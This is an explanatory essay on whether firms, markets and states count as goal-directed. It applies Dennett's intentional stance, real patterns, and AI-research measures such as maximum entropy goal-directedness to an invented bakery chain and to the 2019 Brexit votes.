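# Are firms, markets and states goal-directed? Testing institutions against formal criteria

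## What it means to test an institution for a goal

People speak of institutions as though they had aims. A newspaper reports that a car maker wants to win back market share, an economist says that a market seeks out the cheapest supplier, and historians write of empires pursuing a warm-water port. Here, an institution is a firm, a market, a state, or a part of a state such as a central bank or a legislature. Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuing some goal explains a system's behaviour.

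Researchers in several fields have asked how goal-directed institutions are, mostly independently. Philosophers came to the question through the study of agency, economists through the theory of the firm, and students of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organizations) through self-regulating devices. AI researchers took it up later for a practical reason: in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. Together, these fields have produced criteria precise enough that an institution can fail them.

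### Three things a company's goal could be

A company's "goal" could mean the purpose in its charter, the aims of its members, or the aim that its behaviour reveals. These differ in an invented bakery chain with forty shops. Its charter gives its purpose as bringing good bread to every town in the county. The family that owns most of the shares wants a dividend and, in a few years, a buyer. The head baker cares about the sourdough, and the shop managers care about their bonuses. Over ten years, the company has closed every shop that lost money two years running, including the only bakery in each of four small towns, and has opened new shops only beside busy stations.

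Management teaching distinguishes an organization's official goals from its operative ones. According to OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, official goals appear in the organization's charter, annual report and public statements, and are usually ambiguous and meant to win acceptance. The course notes of UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2* define an operative goal as the end that an organization seeks through its actual operating procedures. Kerr (1975) argues that official goals reliably offend nobody because they leave open which goal comes first when several compete, while operative goals specify where the money will come from.

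Kerr also pointed out that many reward systems encourage the behaviour the rewarder is trying to discourage. Such rewards can make a company's conduct depart from both its charter and everybody's wishes. If the bakery pays its managers by the number of loaves sold, they may sell below cost, though nobody in the company wants that.

The tests concern the aim that an institution's behaviour reveals. A charter shows only what the founders wrote down, and the members' aims are their own rather than the institution's. A market has no charter, and its buyers and sellers pursue their own aims, so a market can have a goal only in this behavioural sense. This sense also lets researchers treat institutions in the same way as mice, thermostats and computer programs, for which they devised many of the criteria.

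Saying that an institution has a revealed aim need not imply that it is truly an agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study "as-if" agency, which is whether a system acts as an agent with certain beliefs and a certain goal would. They leave open whether the system is truly an agent. (The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent.) Most of the tests make sense as tests of as-if agency.

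### Five basic ideas

A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. If the candidate goal (the goal we are testing the institution for) is profit, then a year with a £3 million profit scores 3 and a year with a £1 million loss scores −1.

*Expected utility* is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If utility is profit in millions of pounds, a new shop with an even chance of earning £4 million or losing £2 million has an expected utility of 1. A company that maximizes expected profit would therefore open the shop rather than do nothing and earn 0.

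A choice *reveals a preference* when a system takes one option while another was open to it. If the bakery rents a site by the station when it could have had one in a village at the same rent, it reveals a preference for the station. But McGregor and colleagues stress that we can infer preferences from behaviour only if we already know the beliefs behind it, and beliefs only if we already know the preferences. The directors may have chosen the station only because they wrongly thought that a new bypass was about to empty the village. Beliefs are easier to establish for companies than for mice, since minutes and internal forecasts sometimes show what the directors believed. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, insist that any measure must also distinguish aim from ability. For example, a chain that loses money every year may still be pursuing profit,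 but doing it badly.

*Negative feedback* occurs when a deviation from a reference value triggers an action that reduces the deviation. For example, a shop might bake another batch whenever fewer than fifty loaves are left on the shelf.

The *log score* of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave it probability 0.8 scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and one who gave it 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. Scores nearer to zero are better. Confident mistakes score badly. For example, a forecaster who gave 0.8 to the wrong one of two outcomes gave only 0.2 to the right one and scores ln 0.2 = −1.61.

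MacDermott and colleagues apply the score to a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves toward it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes the mouse is after the cheese, and so gives a probability of 0.8 to its moving that way, scores −0.22 when it does and −1.61 when it doesn't, an average of −0.50. Forecasting 0.5 for each direction would average −0.69. The difference of 0.19 is the *predictive gain* from assuming the goal. It is also the mouse's score on their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares a goal-seeking model with uniform chance.

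### Where the tests disagree

The criteria fall into five families. Under tests of prediction and compression, a system has a goal if assuming the goal lets an observer forecast its behaviour better, or describe it more briefly, than a goal-free account would. A system passes tests of steering if it reaches a small set of outcomes from many starting points, or reaches outcomes that would otherwise be very improbable. It passes tests of feedback control if it keeps some quantity near a reference value by acting against disturbances. Tests of coherence check a body's judgments for contradictions and its preferences for cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Economists test for maximization in market data, for instance by checking whether a firm would have earned more, at the prices it faced, from a production plan it used in another year. A firm that would have earned more violates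 the weak axiom of profit maximization.

A thermostat set to 20°C does well on most of these criteria. It is the textbook case of feedback control. It also steers, since the room returns to 20°C after someone opens a window, and a ranking of temperatures by their distance from 20°C cannot contain a cycle. It buys and sells nothing, so there are no market data to examine. Its result on the prediction test is less clear. An observer who knows only that the device keeps the room at 20°C will predict when the heater switches far better than a coin flip would. But someone who knows that a contact closes below 20°C and opens above it will predict this just as well without referring to goals. Specialists have never agreed on whether a thermostat is an agent. McGregor and colleagues cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook among the works that count simple feedback systems as agents.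 They cite the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas among those who reply that a thermostat only behaves, in some ways, as if it were one.

A ball in a bowl also passes the steering test. It settles at the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns there after a push. The force on it has the form of negative feedback, because the wall gets steeper further from the centre and pushes the ball back more strongly. But if someone tilts the bowl, the ball settles at the new lowest point and nothing returns it to the old one, whereas the thermostat compensates for an open window by running the heater for longer. The ball fails the prediction test against any serious rival explanation. Newton's laws predict its whole path, and assuming that the ball wants to reach the bottom doesn't improve the prediction.

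The parliament is the British House of Commons in the spring of 2019. It had already twice rejected Prime Minister Theresa May's plan for leaving the European Union. On 27 March its members held non-binding votes on eight alternatives and rejected them all (DW, *British MPs vote against all alternative Brexit options*, 2019). On 1 April they voted on four options the Speaker had selected, and none won a majority (UK Parliament, *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes*, 2019).

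Suppose the House's candidate goal is to settle on an outcome that a majority can accept. A forecaster who assumed it had this goal might have given a probability of 0.8, in each of the two rounds, to at least one motion passing. No motion passed in either round, so that forecaster would have received a log score of −1.61 each time, worse than the −0.69 for a coin flip. There is also little sign of steering, since the House still had no majority for any option after twelve votes in six days.

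Rejecting every option on a list is not in itself incoherent. It would be if the list covered every possibility and the House also held that one of them must happen. Separate rejections also cannot show a preference cycle, because that would require votes that compare the options with one another.

The same House could act on procedure. UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019) explains that the timetable motion for the first round secured a further day of debate. The timetable motion for the second round passed by 322 votes to 277. A forecaster who had tried a different candidate goal, such as keeping the Brexit timetable out of the government's hands, would have made rather better predictions.

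### Boundary, candidate goal and baseline

Any verdict on whether an institution is goal-directed depends on where one draws the system's boundary, which candidate goal one tries, and which baseline model (a goal-free model such as chance, habit or last year's choice) the goal has to beat. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency presupposes a reference frame, which consists of prior commitments about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

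In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Companies raise the same question about where to draw the boundary. Suppose the bakery chain owns a flour mill, a separate legal company, which sells it flour below the market price. The mill looks like a poor profit-seeker if we draw the boundary around it alone, but if we draw it around the whole group, the low price only moves money from one company in the group to another.

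The boundary also determines what is left outside, which for most firms includes other firms. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the difficulty by adding a second mouse to the maze. If the two compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and on what each expects the other to expect. Two bakeries on the same street face the same problem. A model with a single agent leaves this interaction out, and models that include it need computations that grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

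If any candidate goal is allowed, everything could pass the test. Abel and colleagues observe that one could credit even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20°C, with the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, and a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. McGregor and colleagues prove that for any deterministic behaviour (one in which the same history always leads to the same action), some combination of goal and beliefs makes exactly that behaviour the unique optimum. This works if the system is assumed to believe that the slightest departure from what it actually does would permanently rule out success. The twelve rejections of 2019 would then be the optimal strategy for a House that believed a single Yes would permanently rule out success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such explanations are rarely if ever fruitful.

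So the tester has to restrict the candidate goals, preferably by naming one before looking at the data. The system should also be able to affect the goal. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches, so its wandering doesn't show how much it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero whenever the system's decisions don't affect the supposed goal.

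Goals can also be specified more or less precisely. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of winning a tennis match versus winning it by a certain margin or in less than a certain time. Similarly, a company's goal might be profit, after-tax profit, or after-tax profit this quarter. No amount of data from years when all three rise together can distinguish between them. The tester needs a case where they diverge, such as an investment that lowers profit this year and raises it in the next five.

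The choice of baseline alone can reverse a verdict. MacDermott and colleagues use uniform chance, which is easy to beat when predicting institutions, because institutions repeat themselves. Suppose that every autumn the bakery either keeps its price list or revises it, and that it keeps the list in nine years out of ten. An observer who reasons from the goal of profit assigns a probability of 0.8 to one of the two options each year and is right eight times out of ten. The observer's average score is −0.50, the same as in the mouse example and better than the coin flip's −0.69. But a forecaster who knows nothing about profit and assigns 0.9 to "no change" every year averages −0.33, so the profit model does worse than this forecast by about as much as it beats chance.

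Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be considered an objective measure, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system it models. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. Goal-directedness does depend on a frame, but "arbitrary" seems too strong, at least for institutions. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits can still be enforced. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, with no proof or formal definition of a frame, and they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing a frame.

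Law and accounting also supply boundaries and quantities that were not invented for the test, such as the registered company, the consolidated group and reported after-tax profit. A tester can check whether the same candidate goal accounts for the behaviour of both the company and the group, and whether it does so better than habit as well as chance. If it passes every comparison, the result is unlikely to come from the choice of frame. If it passes for only one boundary, and only against chance, the sceptics have reason to suspect that it does.

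## The view that organizations are agents: the intentional stance and real patterns

Most philosophers who hold that organizations are agents rely on Dennett's intentional stance. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, finds that much of the literature assumes certain groups are agents because we can interpret and explain their behaviour through this stance. He names Christian List and Philip Pettit among those who assume this, and thinks that Peter French, who wrote about companies in 1979, may do so too. These philosophers' case therefore depends on how well the stance predicts what organizations do.

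### Dennett's procedure

Dennett introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and set it out as a procedure in *True Believers* (1981). He compares it with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out the result from the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how almost anybody can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is for when even the design stance is impractical.

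The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. The observer then works out which beliefs, and next which desires, the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Finally, the observer predicts that the system will act to further its goals based on those beliefs.

Each step has a default. The observer credits the system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the system had good reason to trust. The observer first attributes desires that need no further reason, such as people's desires for survival, food and comfort, and then desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. The observer also assumes perfect rationality and revises it downward as the evidence requires. Without these defaults, the stance would fit any behaviour.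 McGregor and colleagues could make any behaviour optimal only by crediting the system with a bizarre belief, and Dennett would ask how the system acquired that belief.

The lease on one of the bakery chain's shops runs out in March, and the landlord wants £40,000 a year more. The shop made £30,000 last year. The directors see the accounts every month, so by default we assume the company knows both figures. If its goal is profit, it won't renew at that rent. It will bargain, move or close the shop. We can't predict from the procedure which it will do, or who will write to the landlord.

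Dennett accepts this kind of limit. An observer using the intentional stance can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but may be very confident that a particular trader won't buy utilities today. In a typical chess position, the stance narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. He even regards the lack of detail as a strength, because the observer can chain several predictions without knowing exactly how each one will come true.

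Suppose a country gets a third of its gas through a pipeline, and a neighbour shuts the pipeline in October. Ministers know how much gas is in storage and how much homes burn in January. If the state's goal is to get its population through the winter, it will buy gas elsewhere, at a much higher price if necessary. This prediction is fairly safe, but the state's goal was harder to choose than the bakery's. Company law and the accounts at least suggest profit as a firm's goal. A state's candidate goals include security, territory, prosperity and the government's own re-election, and outside an emergency the best policy often depends on which goal is chosen.

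The procedure also yields predictions about a market that are usually right, but we can make the same predictions without treating the market as an agent. After a drought, we might treat the wheat market as knowing that the harvest is short and wanting to put wheat to its most efficient use. We would then predict that the price will rise, that bakers will waste less and that importers will bring in more. Anyone who assumes that farmers, bakers and importers look after their own interests will predict the same things, and can also say who will do what.

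Where the two accounts differ, predictions based on the market's supposed goal tend to be wrong. In waters that nobody owns or polices, the high price of scarce fish gives each crew a reason to keep fishing. If the fish market had efficiency as its goal, the catch would fall when stocks ran low, so that the fish could recover.

Dennett denies that a lectern is an agent, even though we could explain why it stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. He rejects this explanation because it gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The wheat market is a better candidate because its price responds to news. But if we already know what the traders want, supposing that the market wants efficiency doesn't improve our forecast.

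### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed a more exact standard, based on the length of a description. He printed six frames of 900 dots by the same rule (ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on) but with different amounts of random error. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are only a few errors, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. The list grows with the number of errors, and in the frame with the most errors, using the rule saves no bits.

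On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description. A pattern can still be real when many of the dots don't fit it. If a quarter of them don't, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits, so a description that includes both the rule and the exceptions can easily be shorter than the list.

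We can do the same calculation for a firm. Suppose it makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to keep a shop open for another year. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. If a model that assumes the firm seeks profit gets 90% of the decisions right, someone who has the model and the firm's accounts needs to learn only which decisions the model gets wrong.

In an efficient code, an outcome to which the model gave probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Each of the 900 correct predictions therefore takes log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits, and each of the 100 errors takes log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, for a total of 137 + 332 = 469 bits. If stating the goal and the rule for applying it takes another 100 bits, the whole description is 569 bits long, so the firm's pursuit of profit is a real pattern.

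But suppose that the rule "repeat last year's choice" is right 88% of the time. The same calculation gives 529 bits for its hits and misses, and stating such a simple rule takes only 20 more, for a total of 549. The rule is wrong more often than the profit model but still gives a shorter description of the firm.

This result depends on the length of the record. Stating the profit model takes 80 extra bits however long the record is, but the model saves about 0.06 bits on every decision. These savings make up for the 80 bits after about 1,325 decisions.

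The two rules can also be combined. The habit rule is wrong about the 120 decisions in which the firm did something new. Suppose the profit model predicts 80 of these changes and misses 40, and its other 60 errors are predicted changes that never happened. It is then right in 80 of the 140 cases where it predicts a change and in 820 of the 860 where it predicts none. A description that uses both last year's choices and the profit forecasts takes about 371 bits, plus 120 to state the two rules.

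The table gives the total lengths in bits. The second column assumes that each rule stays as accurate over the next thousand decisions.

| Description | 1,000 decisions | 2,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Profit | 569 | 1,038 |
| Habit | 549 | 1,079 |
| Habit and profit together | 491 | 863 |

So a goal-based model that does worse than a habit model can still be worth adding to it. The calculation favours the profit model in one respect, because it doesn't count the accounts as part of the message. The habit model needs only last year's decisions. If the sender also had to transmit the rent and takings of every shop, the profit model would do much worse than the habit model.

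Dennett describes two gamblers, Jones and Brown, in much the same position. Jones bets on a simple pattern and treats the exceptions as noise. Brown has found a further pattern in the noise and makes fewer mistakes, but has to do more calculation for each bet. Brown thinks his pattern is more real, and Jones replies that he is getting just as rich. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation is practical. Scientists face the same choice. The assumption that people in markets are perfectly rational and perfectly informed is one of his examples of an oversimplification that can be attractive despite a high error rate.

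This standard is lenient, because a goal counts as a real pattern if it describes a firm's behavior more compactly than a plain list of what the firm does, and many different goals could do that for the same firm. The lectern example suggests a stricter standard, on which we must learn something from the goal that we didn't already know. If a firm's supposed goal adds nothing to what we know from its habits, it could meet the first standard but not the second.

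Dennett answers the objection that a goal-free method might predict just as well. He imagines Martians whose physics is good enough to predict every movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, down to the vibrations of his vocal cords, without attributing any beliefs to him. Dennett argues that they would still miss something real, because countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

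I find this a convincing reason to prefer the intentional stance to physics, which would need far more information and calculation. It is a much weaker reason to prefer it to habit, which needs less of both. A better reason is that predictions based on habit can't take new circumstances into account. When the landlord asks for another £40,000, "repeat last year's choice" still predicts that the bakery will renew the lease. A record of uneventful years would hardly reveal this weakness.

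Even if a firm's behaviour shows a real pattern, this may not settle which goal the firm has. Dennett thinks two interpretations of a person could both predict well over the long run and yet differ on a decision as grave as suicide, with no deeper fact to make either one correct. The same could be true of "it seeks profit" and "it seeks growth" for many firms.

### Why companies and states, but not markets

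Defenders of corporate agency cite patterns in companies' past behaviour. They also cite the way companies make decisions, which gives us a reason to expect those patterns to continue.

According to French, a company is an agent because it has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of positions and levels of authority, and rules for recognizing when a decision is the company's own. For example, the bakery has decided to close a shop if its directors vote to do so at a properly called meeting, but not if they agree to it in the pub.

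List and Pettit start from agency in general. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, uses their example of a small robot on a table strewn with bottles. Whenever a bottle is lying on its side, the robot rolls over and stands it up. It makes mistakes only when something is set against it, for instance when the lights are off or somebody shows it a photograph of a bottle. According to List and Pettit, a system is an agent if, in normal circumstances, it

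- maintains certain purposes,
- forms reliable representations of its surroundings, and
- reliably acts to satisfy those purposes according to those representations.

Pettit argues that companies meet all of these conditions. They have purposes, perhaps in a rough order of importance. They form reliable judgments about their opportunities and the best means to their ends, and they act on those judgments more or less reliably. Their decision structure also gives us a basis for predicting how they would respond to new evidence. If the bakery has a finance committee that checks every lease against the accounts, we can predict how the bakery would respond to a rent rise unlike any it has faced before, which we couldn't do from its habits.

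Unlike the robot, a company can also speak for itself, through people its rules authorize. Pettit calls agents with this ability *conversable*. He distinguishes reporting an intention from avowing it. People who only report what they seem to intend can later say they misread their own minds. Someone who avows an intention by saying "I'll be there" gives up that excuse but can still say they changed their mind. A promise rules out both excuses.

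When a company's officers sign a loan agreement, they commit the company, so unhappy shareholders can't later claim that the officers got its intention wrong. The members have good reason to stand by what their spokespersons say, since otherwise nobody would rely on the company.

Public commitments of this kind also give an outside observer evidence of what an organization will do. Altner gives the example of Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7. Gregory Lee signed a letter in three American newspapers that admitted the company had fallen short on safety and promised improvements. Lee was not going to redesign the phone himself, and the lawsuits that followed were against Samsung, so the letter was useful mainly for predicting the company's behavior.

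Such statements vary a lot in how much they help with prediction. Pettit sets deception aside for simplicity, and official goals are often, as Kerr points out, too vague to rule anything out. A repayment schedule with dates and penalties is likely to predict a company's behaviour much better than its mission statement.

Speaking for a company also lets plans outlast the people who made them. Morrison and Mota, in *A Theory of Organizational Purpose*, imagine someone who wants to build an airport that will take 40 years to complete. Investors doubt that one person will stay active that long, so nobody wants to commit to supplying thousands of tons of cement. An organization can sustain what Morrison and Mota call a corporate mind, a set of long-lived beliefs and intentions that a supplier can rely on even as the staff change.

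States also have decision structures and spokespersons, and Pettit counts them among the corporate bodies. In the United States, a law needs the support of both houses of Congress and the President, and the Supreme Court can strike it down if it is inconsistent with constitutional commitments. The political scientist Alexander Wendt reached a similar conclusion in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004). Scholars of international relations constantly attribute interests and beliefs to states, and Wendt argued that states really are intentional systems, so these attributions are more than a useful fiction.

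None of these writers' arguments extends to markets. Critics of corporate agency have tried to turn this into an objection. They argue that a company, like a market, is only a web of contracts, and that a web of contracts can't act. Pettit replies that the same reasoning would show that animals are not agents, since animals and trees both consist of cells and trees are not agents. Agency depends on how the parts are organized, and a market has no decision-making structure.

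This answers the critics, but it doesn't quite show that markets fail a test of behaviour. Altner notices a related tension in List and Pettit's work. They say that an agent's performance should determine which attitudes we ascribe to it, and that its make-up gives only indirect evidence. Yet they work out a group's attitudes from its decision procedure and the members' contributions to it.

Judged by behaviour alone, a market might seem to meet the condition about representations, since the price of a bank's shares falls on bad news much as an investor's opinion of the bank would. The market does worse on the other conditions, because it is hard to name a purpose it maintains or anything it does to achieve one once the price has fallen. The traders act on the new price, each for their own reasons.

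### Are the members' roles enough?

Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, accepts that we talk about companies as agents with their own goals and beliefs, but gives what he calls a deflationary account of this talk. Institutions assign roles to people. Each role has a function because the people concerned accept that it does, and the person in the role carries it out partly through their own intentional actions. On this view, "the bakery decided to close the shop" is short for saying that the directors, the property manager and others did certain things in their roles, which doesn't require the company to have a mind of its own.

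List and Pettit's work suggests the reply that a group's attitude on a question doesn't depend only on its members' attitudes on that question. Majority votes on connected questions can produce inconsistent answers even if every member is consistent. To remain a body that others can deal with, the group has to resolve the inconsistency, and it may end up with a position on one of the questions that most of its members reject. An observer who polled the members on that question would then get the group's position wrong.

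Individual employees can differ from their institutions too. Morrison and Mota give the example of a doctor whose views on birth control differ from her hospital's. To predict what she will do on duty, we should go by the hospital's policy.

These examples show that we can't infer a company's position on a question directly from its members' opinions. They don't refute Ludwig, however, because he appeals to what members do in their roles, which includes following a procedure or a policy. The doctor, for example, follows a policy that other people adopted in their own roles. If the members' contributions and the decision procedure together determine the company's attitudes, an observer who knew both could work them out without first assuming that the company had a mind.

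Pettit would agree that some companies have no separate mind, since he says that a body with a single dictatorial spokesperson merely expresses its leader's mind. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations*, discusses the broader worry that all corporations are puppets of outside forces, and argues that companies of the right kind have their own sources of action. We can compare how well the company's supposed goal and the alleged puppeteer's goal predict what the company does. If the bakery had a sole owner who decided everything, we could predict its behavior better by studying the owner.

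Forecasting a large company's behavior from roles would require the organization chart, the rules, the names of the people in each post and a good idea of what each of them thinks. An outsider rarely has this information, and describing it could take far more bits than describing the goal of profit. So even if Ludwig is right about what a company consists of, its goal can still be a real pattern, and the one that requires the least information to predict how the company will respond to a new situation.

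Where the roles are public and the people in them well known, however, we can predict events without attributing a goal to the institution. Dennett asks what would follow if the American Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. We could confidently predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve the Secretary of his duties pending an investigation, that officials would report this at a news conference, and that editorials and letters to the editor would follow. These predictions are about people acting in their roles, and they don't require attributing a goal to the United States. Similarly, someone who had counted the supporters and opponents of each Brexit option in 2019 could have predicted the votes in the House of Commons without attributing a goal to the House.

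## The view that goal-directedness can be measured by prediction

Since 2018, AI researchers have turned Dennett's idea into calculations a computer can carry out. They mainly want to know whether a system they have trained is pursuing a goal, perhaps one nobody gave it. The mathematics doesn't require the system to be a computer program, so in principle it applies to institutions too.

### Agent or device?

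*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. In the first, the system is a device that uses a table to link what it senses directly to what it does. In the second, it is an agent that has a goal and usually takes the best available step toward it. The observer gives each explanation a probability of one half, then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities according to how probable each explanation makes the observed behaviour.

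Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device tables used only the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. The agent's possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. The agent explanation also predicted the path better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When the triangle followed the walls, the device explanation predicted its path much better. Orseau and colleagues comment that someone might say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that a rule for turning right at a wall removes the temptation to say so. However, the experiment didn't test that goal, because it included only the balloons as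 possible goals.

The bakery chain's rule of closing any shop that loses money two years running is a device in this sense. If the company has followed the rule without exception for ten years, the rule will predict closures at least as well as the goal of profit does. This test is harder to pass than one against chance, because the goal has to predict better than any simple rule.

Another of their results comes from a path in which the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. An agent model with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than the device model did, but an agent model that could switch goals predicted it better than either. A company with a new chief executive, or a state after an election, could likewise look aimless to an observer who assumes one goal for the whole record.

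Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on which devices and goals the observer considers.

### Would the system act differently in a different world?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues objected in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this method uses only a system's actual behavior. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does the best possible job of stopping the water, so the method may classify it as an agent. They instead define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if someone widened the pipe, but a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

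In their test, the researcher changes how one part of the world responds to another, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether its way of deciding changes too. The researcher then repeats the experiment with the decision's effects removed. Suppose the bakery raises its prices when commuters become less sensitive to price. If it would still raise them when prices had no effect on sales or anything else, it is following a formula and the price rise has no purpose.

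A similar experiment separates ends from means, which could help with firms that seem to seek either profit or growth. Suppose the county council agreed to pay the bakery a fixed profit each year, however much bread it sold. If the bakery still adjusted its prices whenever its customers' habits changed, it would count as wanting sales for their own sake. If it stopped adjusting them, it would count as having wanted sales only for the profit.

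A thermostat is not an agent by this definition. If somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would switch on the cooler whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Likewise, the bakery's closing rule can't adapt to the news that a housing estate is going up beside a loss-making shop, but the directors can change the rule. The system is therefore an agent only if it includes the directors.

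Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents, decisions and goals under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the researcher must be able to impose any relationship between the variables. Nobody can impose every such relationship on an economy, although governments perform part of the experiment when they change a tax or a regulation.

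### Too many goals fit

Tests like Orseau and colleagues' face a further difficulty. McGregor and colleagues proved that any deterministic behaviour is optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, so systems that are optimal for some goal do not behave in a distinctive way.

Partly random behaviour raises the opposite problem. If choosing between two options at random is optimal, the options must be equally good, so always choosing the same one would also be optimal. A company that picks the cheaper of two suppliers 80% of the time therefore can't be behaving in a uniquely optimal way for any goal in this framework, unless it has some limitation such as a poor memory. Yet we should probably expect a similar record from a company that cares about cost and makes mistakes.

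The framework places one useful constraint on how interpretations change over time. Suppose a phone company needs only one licence and enters two sealed auctions, and must make its second bid before it hears the result of the first. If it won the first, the second bid makes no difference to its goal, so it should bid as though it had lost. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that if a system's behaviour is optimal for certain beliefs and a certain goal, its later behaviour is optimal for the same goal and updated beliefs, provided that the update also assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. An observer can therefore update an existing interpretation from year to year instead of inventing a new one.

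Many interpretations of the same system pass this test, though, and McGregor and colleagues have no way to tell which is better. One solution is to rank candidate goals by how well they predict the system's behavior.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use MEG to rank goals this way, by how much better than uniform chance each goal predicts behaviour. In their example, a mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. A comparable firm books its profit each year in one of two countries and picks the one with the lower tax rate 80% of the time.

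The calculation begins with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The firm's diagram has three variables:

- *S* is which country has the lower rate this year,
- *D* is the country where the firm books its profit, and
- *T* is whether the firm pays the lower rate.

An arrow runs from *S* to *D*, because the firm knows the rates when it decides, and arrows run from both *S* and *D* to *T*. The researcher labels *D* a supposed decision and adds a supposed utility that depends on *T*, here +1 for paying the lower rate and −1 for paying the higher one. We assume that each country has the lower rate in half of all years.

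The researcher now needs a model of what a firm with this goal would do. A firm can pursue a goal badly, so a model of a perfect tax minimizer would be too narrow. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a model for every level of competence, which they define as an average utility that some way of choosing could achieve. In this example the levels run from −1 to 1.

Usually, many ways of choosing achieve the same average. To reach 0.6, the firm has to pay the lower rate in 80% of years. It could choose correctly 80% of the time whichever country is cheaper, or it could choose correctly every time country A is cheaper and 60% of the time when country B is. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random way, the one with the highest entropy, which here is the first, because this adds no assumptions about the firm beyond its level of competence.

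For a single decision, the most random model *m* at each level gives option *d* in situation *s* the probability

*m*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × *u*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β × *u*(*d*′, *s*)),

where *u*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of *d* in that situation and the sum runs over all the options *d*′. The number β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it puts more and more probability on the best option. A negative β describes a firm that tends to choose the worst.

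MEG is the predictive gain of the best of these models:

MEG = max over *m* of E[Σ (ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*))].

Here *k* is the number of options, Σ adds up the decisions, and E averages over what the firm actually does.

Our firm's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the model that best predicts its behaviour has the same average. That model's β is ln 2, so the two exponentials are 2 and ½. The predicted probability of choosing the lower-tax country is therefore 2/2.5 = 0.8. The remaining arithmetic is the same as for the mouse, so MEG is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), out of a maximum of 0.69.

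The table gives the score for several kinds of firm, along with a signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention but don't adopt. The signed score is negative if the firm does worse on the supposed goal than random choice would.

| Where the firm books its profit | MEG | Signed version |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the lower-tax country | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| In the lower-tax country 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
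| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Always in country A | 0 | 0 |
| In the higher-tax country 80% of the time | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Always in the higher-tax country | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Even a firm that always picks the higher tax gets the maximum score, because MEG indicates how unlikely it is that a system's results are an accident, and a firm that pays the higher rate every year isn't doing so by accident. The signed version is better for testing whether firms try to minimize their tax.

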